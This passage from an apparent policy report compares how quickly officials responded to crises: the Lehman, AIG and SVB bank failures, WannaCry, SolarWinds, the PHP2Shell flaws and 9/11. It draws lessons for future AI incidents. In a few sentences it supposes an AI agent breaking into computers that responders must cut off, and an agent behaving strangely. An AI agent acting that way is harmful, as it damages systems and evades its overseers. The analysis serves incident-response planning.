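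However, there is little sign that legal doubts decided the matter at the time. Ball found no record of officials checking before the bankruptcy whether Lehman had enough collateral, and no discussion of section 13(3) as an obstacle. When Bernanke first explained the decision to Congress, on 23 September, he said investors had had time to prepare for Lehman's failure. He gave the legal explanation two weeks later, and has since said he regrets not being more straightforward at first. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission concluded that officials refused a rescue for several reasons, including the lack of a buyer, fear of the political reaction and a mistaken belief that the damage would be manageable, and appealed to the law afterwards. In Ball's view, Paulson effectively made the decision, although only the Fed had the legal authority to do so.

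Faster coordination would not have saved Lehman on either account. Meeting sooner would not have given the Fed a power it lacked, and if the Fed did have the power to rescue Lehman, then a small group of officials met the deadline but made the wrong decision.

### AIG and the laws that took longer

On Tuesday 16 September, about 43 hours after Lehman filed for bankruptcy, the Federal Reserve (2008) announced a loan of up to $85 billion to AIG under section 13(3). It said a disorderly failure of AIG could make already fragile markets worse. Baxter says the Fed treated AIG differently from Lehman because AIG owned sound insurance businesses and handed over their share certificates before receiving any money. Ball replies that nobody could be sure what those privately held companies were worth, and that they may have been worth less than the loan.

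The Fed could therefore lend $85 billion within two days of Lehman's bankruptcy, but its officials had not yet agreed on how serious the wider crisis was. At a meeting on the day of the loan, Bernanke told colleagues he was torn over how to respond, and others feared cutting interest rates would be an overreaction, according to transcripts reported by Carrier Management (2014). The Fed did not cut rates until 8 October. Bernanke later told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that all but one of the major firms that came under pressure in those weeks had been at serious risk of failing.

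Saving banks one at a time would not be enough, and the Treasury needed a new law to do more. On 20 September Paulson sent Congress a three-page request for $700 billion to buy troubled assets. The House of Representatives rejected the resulting bill on 29 September by 228 votes to 205, and the Dow Jones share index fell about 7% that day. The Senate passed a revised bill on 1 October and the House passed it on 3 October. President George W. Bush signed it within hours. The Treasury then decided to buy shares in banks instead of troubled assets, and made the first payments on 28 October, 43 days after Lehman's bankruptcy.

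Some of this time went to securing democratic consent. The three-page proposal would have given one official control of $700 billion, and legislators used the delay to add oversight and limits on executive pay. But a government cannot count on having two weeks for this during a run.

Britain moved faster in October. On Tuesday 7 October the chairman of the Royal Bank of Scotland (RBS) told Darling that the bank would run out of money within hours. The Bank of England kept RBS open with secret loans, and before markets opened on Wednesday the government offered the banks up to £50 billion in capital, along with guarantees for their new borrowing. The following Monday it committed £37 billion to RBS, Lloyds TSB and HBOS. Officials were already working on the plan when RBS called, and ministers could announce it without first winning a vote in Parliament.

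### Silicon Valley Bank and the systemic risk exception

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), the sixteenth-largest bank in the United States, mostly served technology companies. It had put much of their money into long-term bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose. On Wednesday 8 March 2023 it announced a $1.8 billion loss on bond sales and a plan to raise capital. By the end of Thursday customers had withdrawn $42 billion, as My Central Oregon's *Silicon Valley Bank collapse* reported, and on Friday they asked for about $100 billion more. The two amounts made up about four-fifths of the bank's deposits at the end of 2022. Washington Mutual, the largest American bank ever to fail, had lost $16.7 billion in deposits over ten days in September 2008, so customers withdrew money from SVB that Thursday about 25 times as fast.

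California's banking regulator closed SVB on Friday morning, without waiting for the end of the working day. It handed the bank to the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and winds up failed banks. Closing the bank ended the run, but it also stopped customers from withdrawing money they needed to pay their staff. Insurance covered only $250,000 per depositor, and more than 90% of SVB's deposits were uninsured. The FDIC promised insured customers their money by Monday. Uninsured depositors would have to wait for it to sell the bank's assets, and might not get everything back.

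A 1991 law normally requires the FDIC to choose the method that costs its insurance fund least, which usually means that uninsured depositors share the losses. The law allows an exception for failures that threaten the wider economy, and the Congressional Research Service's *Bank Failures* (2023) lists five statutory conditions for using it. Most importantly, at least two-thirds of the FDIC's board and two-thirds of the Fed's board must recommend the exception in writing. The Treasury secretary, after consulting the president, must then determine that the cheapest method would seriously harm the economy or financial stability, and that the proposed action would avoid or reduce the harm.

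In March 2023 this meant at least four of the FDIC's five directors and four of the six Fed governors then in office. The FDIC's board voted unanimously on Sunday 12 March, according to its chairman Gruenberg's (2023) letter to Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen. The Fed's board was also unanimous. That evening Yellen and the two agencies announced in a joint statement that all depositors would have access to all their money on Monday (CLS Blue Sky Blog, *Treasury, Fed, and FDIC Issue Joint Statement*, 2023). They applied the same exception to Signature Bank in New York, which state regulators had closed that day.

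Quartz noted that the government had not treated either bank as systemically important before that weekend. Officials could still act, because the exception depends on the likely effects of a bank's failure, not on whether the bank is on a list. An AI law that covers only developers above a certain size would lack this flexibility.

Officials also had money ready. The FDIC could draw on its insurance fund and had to recover any losses through a levy on other banks. To protect banks that had not failed, the Fed opened a new lending programme, which an existing Treasury fund backed with up to $25 billion, according to Mondaq's *Treasury, Federal Reserve and FDIC take actions to protect bank depositors*. A bank short of cash could borrow against its bonds instead of selling them at a loss.

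The guarantee gave the FDIC time to find a buyer for SVB. The FDIC had tried to sell the bank over the weekend but received no acceptable offer, and First Citizens, a bank in North Carolina, did not take over the deposits and loans until 26 March, according to a list of official statements kept by the American Bankers Association (2023). The wider trouble continued, and First Republic, another Californian bank with many uninsured deposits, failed on 1 May.

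### The British subsidiary

SVB had a separately incorporated British subsidiary, SVB UK, with about £6.7 billion of deposits. On Friday evening the Bank of England said it intended to put SVB UK into insolvency. Depositors would have received up to £85,000 each quickly and waited for the rest. The Bank considered SVB UK too small to threaten the financial system, but technology companies warned ministers over the weekend that many of them would be unable to pay their staff. By 7 a.m. on Monday 13 March, HSBC had bought SVB UK for £1. Customers kept all their money, and taxpayers contributed nothing.

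The Bank of England could arrange this because of the Banking Act 2009, which Parliament passed after the failures of the previous two years. The Act lets the Bank transfer a failing bank's shares to a private buyer without its shareholders' consent. The Bank can also move the business to a temporary "bridge" bank, or recapitalise the failing bank by imposing losses on its shareholders and creditors. Before the Bank uses these powers, regulators must find that the failing bank is failing or likely to fail and that nothing else is likely to save it in time. The Bank must also conclude that intervention is necessary in the public interest and would work better than insolvency.

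The Act also gives the Treasury an unusual power to change other laws by order to allow a rescue. Large British banks must keep ordinary customers' deposits separate from riskier business, and those rules would have obstructed HSBC's support for SVB UK, its new subsidiary. On Monday the Treasury issued an order exempting SVB UK. Fifteen years earlier, a British company-law requirement had helped stop Barclays from buying Lehman. The cases differ, because that requirement protected Barclays' shareholders and Darling opposed the deal anyway, but by 2023 the Treasury could remove a legal obstacle to a rescue over a weekend.

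### Why some decisions took days and others weeks

| Response | Start of the clock | Announced or signed | Time taken | New legislation first? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIG loan | Lehman files, 15 September 2008 | 16 September | 43 hours | No |
| US rescue fund | Lehman files, 15 September 2008 | 3 October | 18 days | Yes |
| British bank recapitalisation | RBS warns the chancellor, 7 October 2008 | 8 October | Under 1 day | No |
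| SVB guarantee | Regulator closes the bank, 10 March 2023 | 12 March | Just over 2 days | No |
| Sale of SVB UK | Bank of England announces insolvency, 10 March 2023 | 13 March | Just over 2 days | No |

The starting points involve some judgement. AIG had warned the New York Fed on 12 September, so its loan could equally count as taking four days. But no reasonable starting point would bring the American rescue fund close to the others. Statutory powers already in place best explain the difference. Such powers are not sufficient, however, if Ball is right that the Fed had the power to rescue Lehman and chose not to use it. Whether governments hold comparable powers over AI developers is a separate legal question.

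Having few decision-makers clearly helped in 2023, when eleven board members, one cabinet secretary and the president could settle the matter. An even smaller group handled Lehman in 2008, but it needed the agreement of British officials who were not in the room and who would bear the risk if the deal went wrong. A serious AI incident could easily require the same kind of agreement across borders, with the developer in one country and the victims or data centres in another.

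Having money available mattered most where no buyer was ready. The FDIC could pay SVB's depositors on Monday and recover its losses from other banks later, whereas Paulson had no fund he could use to recapitalise Lehman. When SVB's British arm was sold, HSBC provided the money from its own balance sheet.

Continuous data on banks helped officials detect that a bank was in trouble, but it was much less useful for predicting how its failure would affect everyone else. Supervisors had plenty of information about SVB, and the New York Fed had people inside Lehman and could see its cash draining away, but the Fed misunderstood how Lehman's London arm obtained money.

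Practice probably helped, although its effect is hard to separate from that of experience. The FDIC had closed more than 500 banks between 2008 and 2020, so its staff knew how to take over a bank on a Friday and reopen it on a Monday. In October 2014, American and British officials had also rehearsed the failure of a large international bank. Yellen, Gruenberg and Andrew Bailey, who was governor of the Bank of England by 2023, took part. SVB, by contrast, had not tested its access to the Fed's emergency loans in 2022, and on the Thursday of the run it could not move enough collateral in time.

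On each of these weekends, officials had to act before markets opened on Monday, and people decide faster when they cannot postpone a decision. The weekend also gave them two days to deliberate while the harm grew slowly or not at all, because Lehman's creditors could not withdraw much on a Saturday and closing SVB on Friday had stopped its run. Stock exchanges create shorter pauses with automatic trading halts. An AI agent that is breaking into computers keeps working through the weekend, so responders would have to create a pause by cutting off its access before they could use a similar timetable.

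### Earlier warnings and the cost of quick rescues

Measuring the authorities' response to SVB only from the week of the run overstates how well they did. In November 2021, sixteen months before the bank failed, Fed supervisors identified serious weaknesses in how it managed its cash. By March 2023 it had 31 unresolved supervisory warnings, about three times the average for similar banks. In its April review, the Federal Reserve (2023) concluded that supervisors had not fully appreciated the bank's vulnerabilities as it grew, and had not done enough to make it fix the ones they found.

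The review also blamed a 2018 relaxation of the rules for medium-sized banks. American Action Forum's *A mea culpa from the Fed* disputes that and blames inflation and the Fed's rapid interest rate increases. Both explanations can be true, since higher rates caused the losses and stricter rules might have made SVB prepare for them. Neither excuses the supervisors for leaving so many warnings unresolved. They could act decisively once depositors were queuing, but had no comparable deadline while the bank still looked profitable.

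Critics of the guarantee objected instead to moral hazard, the tendency of people to take more risks when they expect someone else to cover the losses. Ken Griffin, the founder of the hedge fund Citadel, told the Financial Times that SVB's depositors would have lost little and that the losses would have taught a useful lesson. Defenders replied that the bank's shareholders were not protected and its senior managers lost their jobs. They also doubted that a small company could judge a bank's bond portfolio when professional supervisors had failed to correct it. That argument is good for a start-up with a payroll account, but weaker for the large investors and companies that kept hundreds of millions of dollars at SVB. The levy kept the cost off the federal budget, but it made other banks pay for SVB's mistakes.

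Some evidence from 2008 suggests that one rescue can slow the response to the next failure. Bear Stearns shareholders had received $10 a share in a deal the Fed helped to finance. Paulson recalled that Lehman's chief executive, Richard Fuld, then refused to consider any offer below that price, even as Paulson's staff urged him to sell. Baxter testified that Fuld had never expected a bailout, but also told the inquiry that on the final weekend Lehman's team "kept thinking that they were going to be bailed out". Paulson told Valukas that he took moral hazard seriously but considered financial stability more important.

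Congress answered the critics in 2010 by narrowing the emergency powers. The Fed may no longer lend to a single failing company as it did to AIG, and must offer loans through a broad programme that the Treasury secretary approves. The FDIC can now use the systemic risk exception only for a bank that has gone into receivership. But the same law let the FDIC wind up large financial companies other than banks, a power nobody had when Lehman failed.

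## Cyberattacks: WannaCry, SolarWinds and PHP2Shell

Officials cannot halt a cyberattack the way regulators halt a bank run, and most of the computers at risk belong to somebody else. In May 2017 the WannaCry malware spread through English hospitals faster than officials could agree on who was in charge. In 2020 Russian intelligence officers spent months inside American government networks through software made by the company SolarWinds, because nobody recognised the breach. In October 2026 news leaked of two critical flaws, together called PHP2Shell, in the software behind most websites. Several governments reacted within a day or two, and the flaws have so far done much less damage than they feared.

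### WannaCry in English hospitals

WannaCry was ransomware, software that locks a victim's files and demands payment to unlock them. Most ransomware of the time needed somebody to open a malicious attachment, but WannaCry spread by itself. It used a weakness in the part of Windows that shares files between computers, and each infected machine searched for others with the same weakness on its own network and across the internet. It hit more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries.

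England's National Health Service (NHS) had many vulnerable machines, though it was not a specific target. The *Investigation* (2017) by the National Audit Office, which audits British public spending, reconstructs how the NHS responded on Friday 12 May. The table adds the start of the attack, the domain registration and the COBR meeting.

| British time | Event |
|---|---|
| About 8:45 am | WannaCry starts spreading worldwide |
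| Late morning | The first NHS trusts report problems |
| 1:06 pm | NHS England's emergency team first hears of the attack |
| 4 pm | NHS England declares a national major incident |
| Shortly after 4 pm | A researcher registers the web domain that stops the spread |
| 6:45 pm | Officials decide that NHS England will lead the response |
| Saturday 13 May | COBR meets |

Officials took almost three hours from the first notification to recognise the WannaCry incident, and nearly three more to choose who would lead the response. WannaCry was both a cyber security problem and a major incident. The Department of Health led on cyber security, while NHS England, which oversaw the health service's daily operations, led on major incidents such as train crashes. The department had written a plan that set out who should do what in a cyberattack, but had never tested it with local organisations. Hospital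 staff therefore reported the attack to whichever body they thought of first, including the local police, and received advice from several places at once.

The attack also disrupted the communications needed to coordinate a response. Many trusts, the public bodies that run hospitals and other services, had lost email or switched it off as a precaution. National officials telephoned chief executives, and front-line staff exchanged information on WhatsApp. NHS England's IT team had no on-call rota, so its staff came in voluntarily.

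WannaCry disrupted at least 80 of England's 236 trusts and locked 34 of them out of their devices. The other 46 lost services, some because they shared systems with an infected trust and others because they had disconnected themselves. The National Audit Office attributes some of these disconnections to the lack of timely central advice. Disconnecting was sensible for a hospital that did not know what was happening, but it also cut the hospital off from any later advice.

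The malware also infected 603 other NHS organisations, nearly all of them family doctors' practices. Five hospitals had to send emergency patients elsewhere. NHS England identified 6,912 appointments cancelled because of the attack and estimated the total at about 19,500. No NHS organisation reported harm to a patient.

The home secretary, Amber Rudd, chaired a COBR meeting on Saturday. By then the malware had stopped locking new machines, so COBR could help with the considerable recovery work but played no part in containing the attack.

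### How a web domain stopped the spread

Marcus Hutchins, a 22-year-old British researcher who worked for an American security company, obtained a copy of WannaCry on Friday afternoon. When he ran it on a test machine, he saw it try to contact a long, meaningless web address that nobody owned. He registered the address for about $11. This was routine for him, because researchers often take over the addresses that malware contacts so they can count the infected computers.

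Hutchins did not know that registering the address had also switched the malware off. Before locking any files, WannaCry tried to contact the address, and it shut down if it got a response. Its developers may have added this check to make the malware harder to study, since some test systems respond as if every web address exists. Once the address was registered, WannaCry shut down on newly infected computers around the world without locking their files. The National Audit Office dates the kill-switch to Friday evening, probably because researchers needed a few hours to understand what the registration had done.

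The timing of the kill-switch made a visible difference. Of the 34 trusts that WannaCry locked out, 29 were in the north of England or the Midlands and east. NHS England believed this was because the malware had reached them earlier in the day, before the kill-switch took effect, and not because their security was worse. Health officials later found 92 more organisations whose systems had tried to contact the kill-switch address. Some were probably just running security checks, but others may have been infected and spared by the kill-switch.

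No committee could have acted this quickly, because convening one would have taken longer than the whole task. Hutchins needed a sample of the malware, some skill and a payment card, but nobody's permission. Technical staff at a government agency could have done the same if their managers let them act on their own judgement, so the case is a good argument for delegating authority over cheap, low-risk steps in advance. It gives little reason to rely on outside researchers, since WannaCry happened to contain an off switch and modified versions without a working one appeared within days.

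Officials had a much better opportunity before the attack. Microsoft released a fix on 14 March 2017, and NHS Digital, the health service's technology agency, sent alerts on 17 March and 28 April telling trusts to install it. The first alert came eight weeks before WannaCry. But NHS Digital could not compel a trust to act, and the Department of Health had no formal way to check whether trusts had complied. NHS Digital had inspected the cyber security of 88 trusts before the attack, and all had failed.

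After the attack, officials quickly told trusts to confirm by midnight on Friday that they had installed the fix or repaired the damage, and NHS Digital sent 54 staff to hospitals. The weekend helped, as it had with failing banks, but this time because most doctors' practices were closed and technicians could work on their computers before patients returned. By Sunday evening 44% of practices had installed the necessary fixes. So a central order to confirm patching was feasible, and it would have been far more useful in March.

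### SolarWinds: a breach that nobody recognised

In the SolarWinds case, almost all the delay came before any official knew of the emergency. The Texas company SolarWinds made Orion, which organisations use to monitor their computer networks. Hackers had entered the company's network as early as January 2019, according to *Cybersecurity* (2022), a review by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. The US government later identified the hackers as Russia's foreign intelligence service.

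The hackers inserted hidden code into Orion while SolarWinds was building it, and from March 2020 the company unknowingly sent that code to up to 18,000 customers in ordinary software updates. The updates carried the company's genuine digital signature, so customers' security systems trusted them. After installation the code stayed inactive for about two weeks, then contacted the hackers, who chose which victims to explore further. They then compromised nine federal agencies and about 100 companies.

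The Justice Department had one early chance to uncover the operation in May 2020, when its staff noticed suspicious traffic from a server running Orion and called in outside investigators. But nobody realised that Orion itself carried the malicious code and that thousands of other customers had installed it. A central body that compared odd reports from many agencies might have found the pattern, although one unexplained server would not have stood out among the many that agencies deal with.

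FireEye, a private security company, exposed the operation after finding that the hackers had broken into its own network. Its staff had noticed an unfamiliar phone registered to an employee's account. The company announced on 8 December 2020 that hackers had stolen some of its tools, then traced the break-in to Orion and published its findings on 13 December. No general federal law required companies to report such intrusions at the time. If FireEye had repaired its own network and kept quiet, the hackers could have stayed in other victims' networks for longer.

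The official response then took days. The NSC met about the breach on Saturday 12 December. On Sunday the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the American civilian cyber defence agency, ordered federal civilian agencies to disconnect Orion at once and confirm by noon on Monday that they had. On 16 December the NSC activated a special coordination group for the incident, according to GAO's *SolarWinds Cyberattack Demands Significant Federal and Private Sector Response*.

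The hackers sent out their first malicious updates about 260 days before FireEye published its findings, and the coordination group formed three days after publication. Even if the group had formed instantly, the time from the first updates to a coordinated response would have fallen by only about 1%.

CISA's order also came before the group existed. A 2015 law allows the homeland security secretary, and CISA on the secretary's behalf, to issue emergency directives to civilian agencies, so CISA did not have to wait for other departments to agree. The directive closed the original route into the agencies, but the hackers had already stolen passwords and created other ways back in, and removing them took months.

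### Presidential Policy Directive 41 and its coordination group

The group that formed on 16 December was a Cyber Unified Coordination Group. President Barack Obama provided for such groups in Presidential Policy Directive 41, which he issued in July 2016 to assign responsibilities before a cyber incident occurs. Under the directive, the FBI leads the investigation and the pursuit of the attackers, the Department of Homeland Security, now through CISA, leads technical help for the victims, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence leads intelligence support. The victim remains responsible for its own systems.

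Routine incidents need nothing more. The agencies form a Unified Coordination Group for a "significant" incident, meaning one likely to cause demonstrable harm to national security, foreign relations, the economy, public confidence, civil liberties or public health and safety. The NSC's Principals Committee, its Deputies Committee or its standing group on cyber policy can order this, and two or more agencies in the standing group can request it. The agencies' power to request a coordination group is a sensible safeguard, because a busy White House cannot delay the response simply by failing to schedule a meeting.

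Like COBR, the group gives its members no new powers. Its members in the SolarWinds case were the FBI, CISA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, with support from the National Security Agency (NSA).

American officials also use a common scale of severity, which Matthews, in *US's nationwide response plan for 'black' level cyber attack*, sets out:

| Level | Colour | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
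| 0 | White | Unconfirmed or insignificant |
| 1 | Green | Unlikely to have wider consequences |
| 2 | Yellow | Could have wider consequences |
| 3 | Orange | Expected to have a measurable impact on areas such as national security, public safety or the economy |
| 4 | Red | Severe, with significant consequences expected |
| 5 | Black | Imminent threat to essential infrastructure, government stability or American lives |

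An incident counts as significant from level 3 upwards. The scale helps agencies agree on how serious a known incident is, but it is less useful when facts are missing. Level 0 covers both trivial and unconfirmed events, so an early report of a potential catastrophe could get the same rating as a nuisance. The Justice Department's odd server in May 2020 would have scored very low, and an AI developer's first report that an agent had behaved strangely might score equally low.

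In early 2021 the government formed a second group, after hackers whom the White House later linked to China exploited flaws in Microsoft Exchange, a widely used email server. This time the group included private companies. Microsoft released a tool that let small organisations protect their servers with one click, and the number of vulnerable servers fell quickly. The government stood down both groups on 19 April 2021. The White House's *Statement by Deputy National Security Advisor for Cyber and Emerging Technology* (2021) listed the involvement of private companies, at both executive and working level, as a lesson for future incidents.

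Agencies told GAO that a central forum had improved coordination. They also said that sharing information with each other was often slow and difficult, and that some agencies had not kept the records investigators needed. A group that forms in three days still has to wait for evidence, and it may never get evidence deleted months earlier. Investigators of an AI incident would have the same problem if the developer had not kept logs of what its agents did.

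The National Cyber Incident Response Plan, which the government published in 2016, turns the directive into more detailed procedures. CISA released a redraft in December 2024 and took public comments until 14 February 2025. The government does not appear to have finalised the redraft, since Matthews still described it as a draft in late 2026.

The government could still form a coordination group without the final version of the redraft, since it formed both earlier groups under the 2016 plan. But the redraft was supposed to give companies and other outsiders a clearer way to take part, and without it officials may have to improvise their role again. Meanwhile, CISA has worked on its own readiness. *CISA outlines internal plan to swiftly address cyber, infrastructure threats* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the agency gave staff guidance on what senior officials need to know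 about major risks and the agency's ability to respond.

### PHP2Shell: the secret that leaked

PHP is a programming language that web servers use to generate pages. By some estimates, more than 70% of websites use it. In 2026, security researchers auditing PHP with the help of AI models reported two critical flaws. An attacker could send a specially designed request that made a server run out of memory and corrupt the data stored there. Under some conditions, the attacker could then run any command on the server without a password.

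A PHP developer had already spotted one of the flaws in 2024. *A structural failure* (Constantin, 2026) describes the response, drawing on an account by the PHP Foundation, which funds work on the language. The small security team drafted several repairs, but each had a drawback. One would have broken existing websites, another would have made servers easier to knock offline, and a third would have required changes to thousands of add-ons. The team decided by consensus and feared choosing wrongly, so the work stalled and restarted for months. Nobody had yet found a practical attack, which made it easy to put other problems first. The Foundation later called the delay "a structural failure".

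The team prepared fixes for release on 22 October 2026. Until then the details were under embargo, so only a limited circle of companies and agencies knew about the flaws and could prepare, on condition that they told nobody else. On 20 October, at about 15:00 UTC, the flaws' reference numbers began to circulate online. A forum user who did not know about the embargo had leaked the news by accident, according to Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean*.

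The leak contained no technical details, but any capable hacker could tell from it where to look. About five hours later Calif, one of the firms that had reported the flaws, mistakenly published a video of its attack working. Calif deleted the video, but copies spread.

The Foundation brought the release forward by one day, to 21 October. Publishing the fixes immediately would have left many users with no easy way to install them, because the organisations that package PHP for different operating systems had not finished their work. Attackers can also study a fix to find the flaw it repairs. Chainguard, a software supplier, shipped its fixes before the embargo ended, and its chief executive said reports of attacks justified this. *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* (Barnes, 2026) argues that those reports do not withstand scrutiny and that Chainguard made the wrong decision.

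### What governments and operators did

Britain responded quickly because its officials knew in advance. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the country's cyber defence agency, had worked with security companies before the announcement so they could prepare protection for their customers. Liz Lloyd, the minister responsible for cyber security, told the House of Lords on 22 October that the government had acted before public disclosure. By then 32 government services were offline and four more were partly unavailable, mostly as a precaution during updates, according to Xinhua's *32 British gov't services offline amid PHP security threat* (2026). The prime minister's office said no large public service was affected.

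In its alert of 21 October, the NCSC advised organisations to find every system that used PHP and update those exposed to the internet first. If they could not update, they should apply a temporary protection, and if that was impossible or too slow, consider taking the system offline. An administrator could follow these instructions at night without consulting a minister. In France, the interior ministry put all its websites into maintenance mode, and Finland's state IT provider took public network services offline.

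In the United States, CISA and the NSA both urged organisations to install the fixes. *Patch PHP Vulnerabilities Now* (Hale, 2026) reported that CISA did so on 21 October, the day the fixes came out, when it had not yet seen any attacks. CISA made them mandatory for federal civilian agencies on the evening of Monday 26 October, when it added both flaws to its catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to exploit. The deadline was Thursday 29 October, so an agency that did only what CISA required could have waited eight days after the release.

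Companies and other organisations did most of the work without any government ordering them to. *Tech and Security Companies Respond to PHP2Shell Vulnerabilities* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Cisco, Palo Alto Networks, Fortinet and Red Hat checked their own products and published advice, and security firms sent their customers tools for detecting attacks. Two English councils, Oxfordshire and Hillingdon, took their websites down, and both homepages were back by early Thursday afternoon.

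By 27 October, operators had installed the fixes on more than 10 million of the 42 million PHP services visible on the internet, according to a count by the monitoring company Censys (Greig, 2026, *CISA warns of PHP bug exploitation attempts*). That is a lot for six days, but about three-quarters of the services still lacked the fixes. Many websites run versions of PHP so old that their owners probably cannot update them. CISA can order federal civilian agencies to act, but it has no such authority over private website owners.

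### How much exploitation followed

Security companies reported thousands of attempted attacks, but far fewer successful ones. Some said that attempts began on 17 October, three days before the leak and four days before the fixes (Arghire, 2026, *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*). If so, the embargo had already failed when the forum user posted. But Barnes disputes the early reports, and Sophos and Palo Alto Networks each announced that week that attacks had succeeded, then withdrew the claim.

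CISA counts attempts as well as successes as "active exploitation", so a listing in its catalogue does not show that an attack succeeded. The most detailed public evidence comes from Adel Karimi, a security specialist at the AI company Perplexity, who ran decoy servers to attract attackers. On 24 October, intruders used one of the flaws to run commands on three of these servers. Karimi warned that his servers' unusual setup made the attack easier (Constantin, 2026, *PHP2Shell flaws exploited*).

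Dream, an Israeli security company, made the more serious claim that attackers had combined flaws to take full control of 25 servers, including systems linked to the US government. *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (Corvin, 2026) puts the number at 24 firewalls and connects the attackers to China. These would be important targets, but very few compared with the roughly 30 million services that were still unpatched.

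Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, asks whether the episode was a real emergency or mass hysteria. Fast patching cannot fully explain the limited damage, because most servers were still unpatched when the alarm peaked. A more likely explanation is that the flaws were hard to exploit reliably. Experts began saying so within days, when nobody had yet published an attack that worked well.

Even so, the first precautions were reasonable given what officials knew on 21 October. Attackers who could enter most of the world's websites without a password could have done enormous harm, while the main harm to Britain from the precautions was that some small services went offline for a day or so. Officials could easily reverse a mistaken shutdown of this kind, but not the theft of a database. The judgement would be different for a hospital's records system or a payment network, because disconnecting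 these can itself hurt people, as the English trusts found in 2017.

The interval between a fix and an attack matters more for future emergencies than the number of victims. WannaCry struck 59 days after Microsoft's fix. With PHP2Shell, intruders were running commands on Karimi's decoys three days after the fix was released and five days before CISA's deadline. AI may have helped shorten the interval, but two cases cannot establish that, and attackers sometimes moved within days before capable AI models existed. Whatever the cause, a government that waits for confirmed attacks before issuing a binding order, and then allows three more days, will sometimes finish after the attackers have arrived.

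## 11 September 2001 and the 2010 flash crash: emergencies lasting minutes

Even with the PHP2Shell flaws, officials had a few days before the first well-documented intrusions. On 11 September 2001, American air defence had nine minutes' warning of the first hijacked airliner and none of the other three. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, American share prices fell by more than 5% in five minutes, and most had recovered by 3 p.m. Agency heads had no time to meet in either emergency. The most useful responses were decisions by air traffic managers who did not wait for a meeting, and a five-second halt to trading in Chicago that an automatic rule triggered.

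### What air defence knew, and when

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) directs civilian air traffic in the United States. The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint command with Canada, defends both countries' airspace. All four hijackings occurred in NORAD's northeast sector, which had four armed fighter jets on alert, two in Massachusetts and two in Virginia. The 9/11 Commission, the official American inquiry, used tapes, logs and radar data to establish when each organisation learned of each hijacking.

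| Flight | Civilian controllers suspect a hijacking | Air defence first hears of the flight | Crash | Warning of a hijacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American 11 | 8:25 am | 8:38 am | 8:46 am | 9 minutes |
| United 175 | 8:53 am | 9:03 am | 9:03 am | None |
| American 77 | By 9:21 am | 9:34 am, as a missing aircraft | 9:37 am | None |
| United 93 | 9:32 am | 10:07 am | 10:03 am | None |

Civilian controllers suspected each hijacking at least ten minutes before air defence heard of the flight, so notification took up much of the available time. In May 2003, however, NORAD officials testified that they had learned of the United 93 hijacking at 9:16, which would have given them 47 minutes to respond. The flight was still proceeding normally at that time. Without the tapes, the public record would have shown a slow military response to a prompt warning that was never given.

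The official procedure made late notification likely. A controller who suspected a hijacking would tell a supervisor, and managers would pass the report up to FAA headquarters in Washington. The hijack coordinator there would ask the Pentagon's National Military Command Center for fighters. The command center would seek approval from the defence secretary's office, and the order would go down NORAD's chain of command. The fighters were only supposed to follow five miles behind the airliner. The procedure assumed there would be time for these steps and that the hijackers did not intend to crash.

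Controllers in Boston ignored the procedure and telephoned the northeast sector directly about American 11. The sector's commander, Colonel Robert Marr, asked his superior, General Larry Arnold, for permission to launch fighters. Arnold recalled telling him to "go ahead and scramble them, and we'll get authorities later". The fighters took off at 8:53, fifteen minutes after Boston's call and about six minutes after American 11 crashed.

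An earlier call probably would not have saved the North Tower. If Boston had called at 8:25 and everyone had then responded as quickly as they actually did, the fighters would have taken off at about 8:40, 153 miles from New York. They would have needed to average around 1,400 miles an hour to arrive before the crash, and they had no permission to shoot.

The delay over United 93 is harder to excuse. At 9:36 controllers in Cleveland asked whether anyone had requested fighters and offered to call a nearby base. The FAA's national Command Center replied that people well above them had to make that decision. Thirteen minutes later the Command Center raised the question with FAA headquarters, where an official replied that "everybody just left the room". Headquarters had known of the hijacking since 9:34 but never asked the military for help. A monograph in the Rutgers Law Review attributes the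 FAA's failure to report United 175 to its preoccupation with American 11, and its failure to report American 77 to the loss of radar and radio contact. Neither explanation fits United 93, which controllers followed for most of its final half hour.

### Three conferences and an order to shoot

Between 9:20 and 9:29 the FAA, the White House and the Pentagon each started a multi-agency conference call. Before 10:00 none of the calls included the right people from both the FAA and the military. The military joined the FAA's call only briefly. Senior FAA officials joined the White House videoconference, but none of the Defense Department officials managing the crisis took part in its first hour. The Pentagon's operators struggled to add the FAA to their call because of equipment problems and difficulty finding secure telephone numbers. An FAA representative did not join until 10:17, and had no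 responsibility for hijackings and no access to the agency's decision-makers.

Officials had long understood that only the president or the defence secretary could order pilots to shoot down an airliner. Between 10:10 and 10:15, a military aide told Vice President Dick Cheney, in the White House shelter, that a hijacked aircraft was 80 miles away. Cheney authorised fighters to engage it, and a witness recalled that he decided almost instantly. Cheney and President George W. Bush both remembered an earlier call in which Bush had approved the idea. The 9/11 Commission found no documentary evidence of that call, but the records are incomplete. Bush confirmed the authorisation by 10:20.

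The aircraft was United 93, which had already crashed after its passengers fought the hijackers. The order reached the northeast sector at 10:31 through NORAD's internal chat system. The sector's officers were unsure what it meant or how pilots should carry it out, so they did not pass it on. The NORAD pilots received orders only to identify aircraft by type and tail number. At 10:39 Cheney told the defence secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, that the pilots had the order and that he understood they had already shot down a couple of aircraft.

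NORAD officials maintained that they would have stopped United 93 if the passengers had not, but the Commission doubted it. It estimated that the flight would have reached Washington between 10:13 and 10:23, 8 to 18 minutes before the sector received permission to shoot. Cheney needed only seconds to decide, so a quicker decision-maker would not have helped much. Most of the time was spent getting accurate information to him and a usable order from him to the pilots.

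### Orders that needed no meeting

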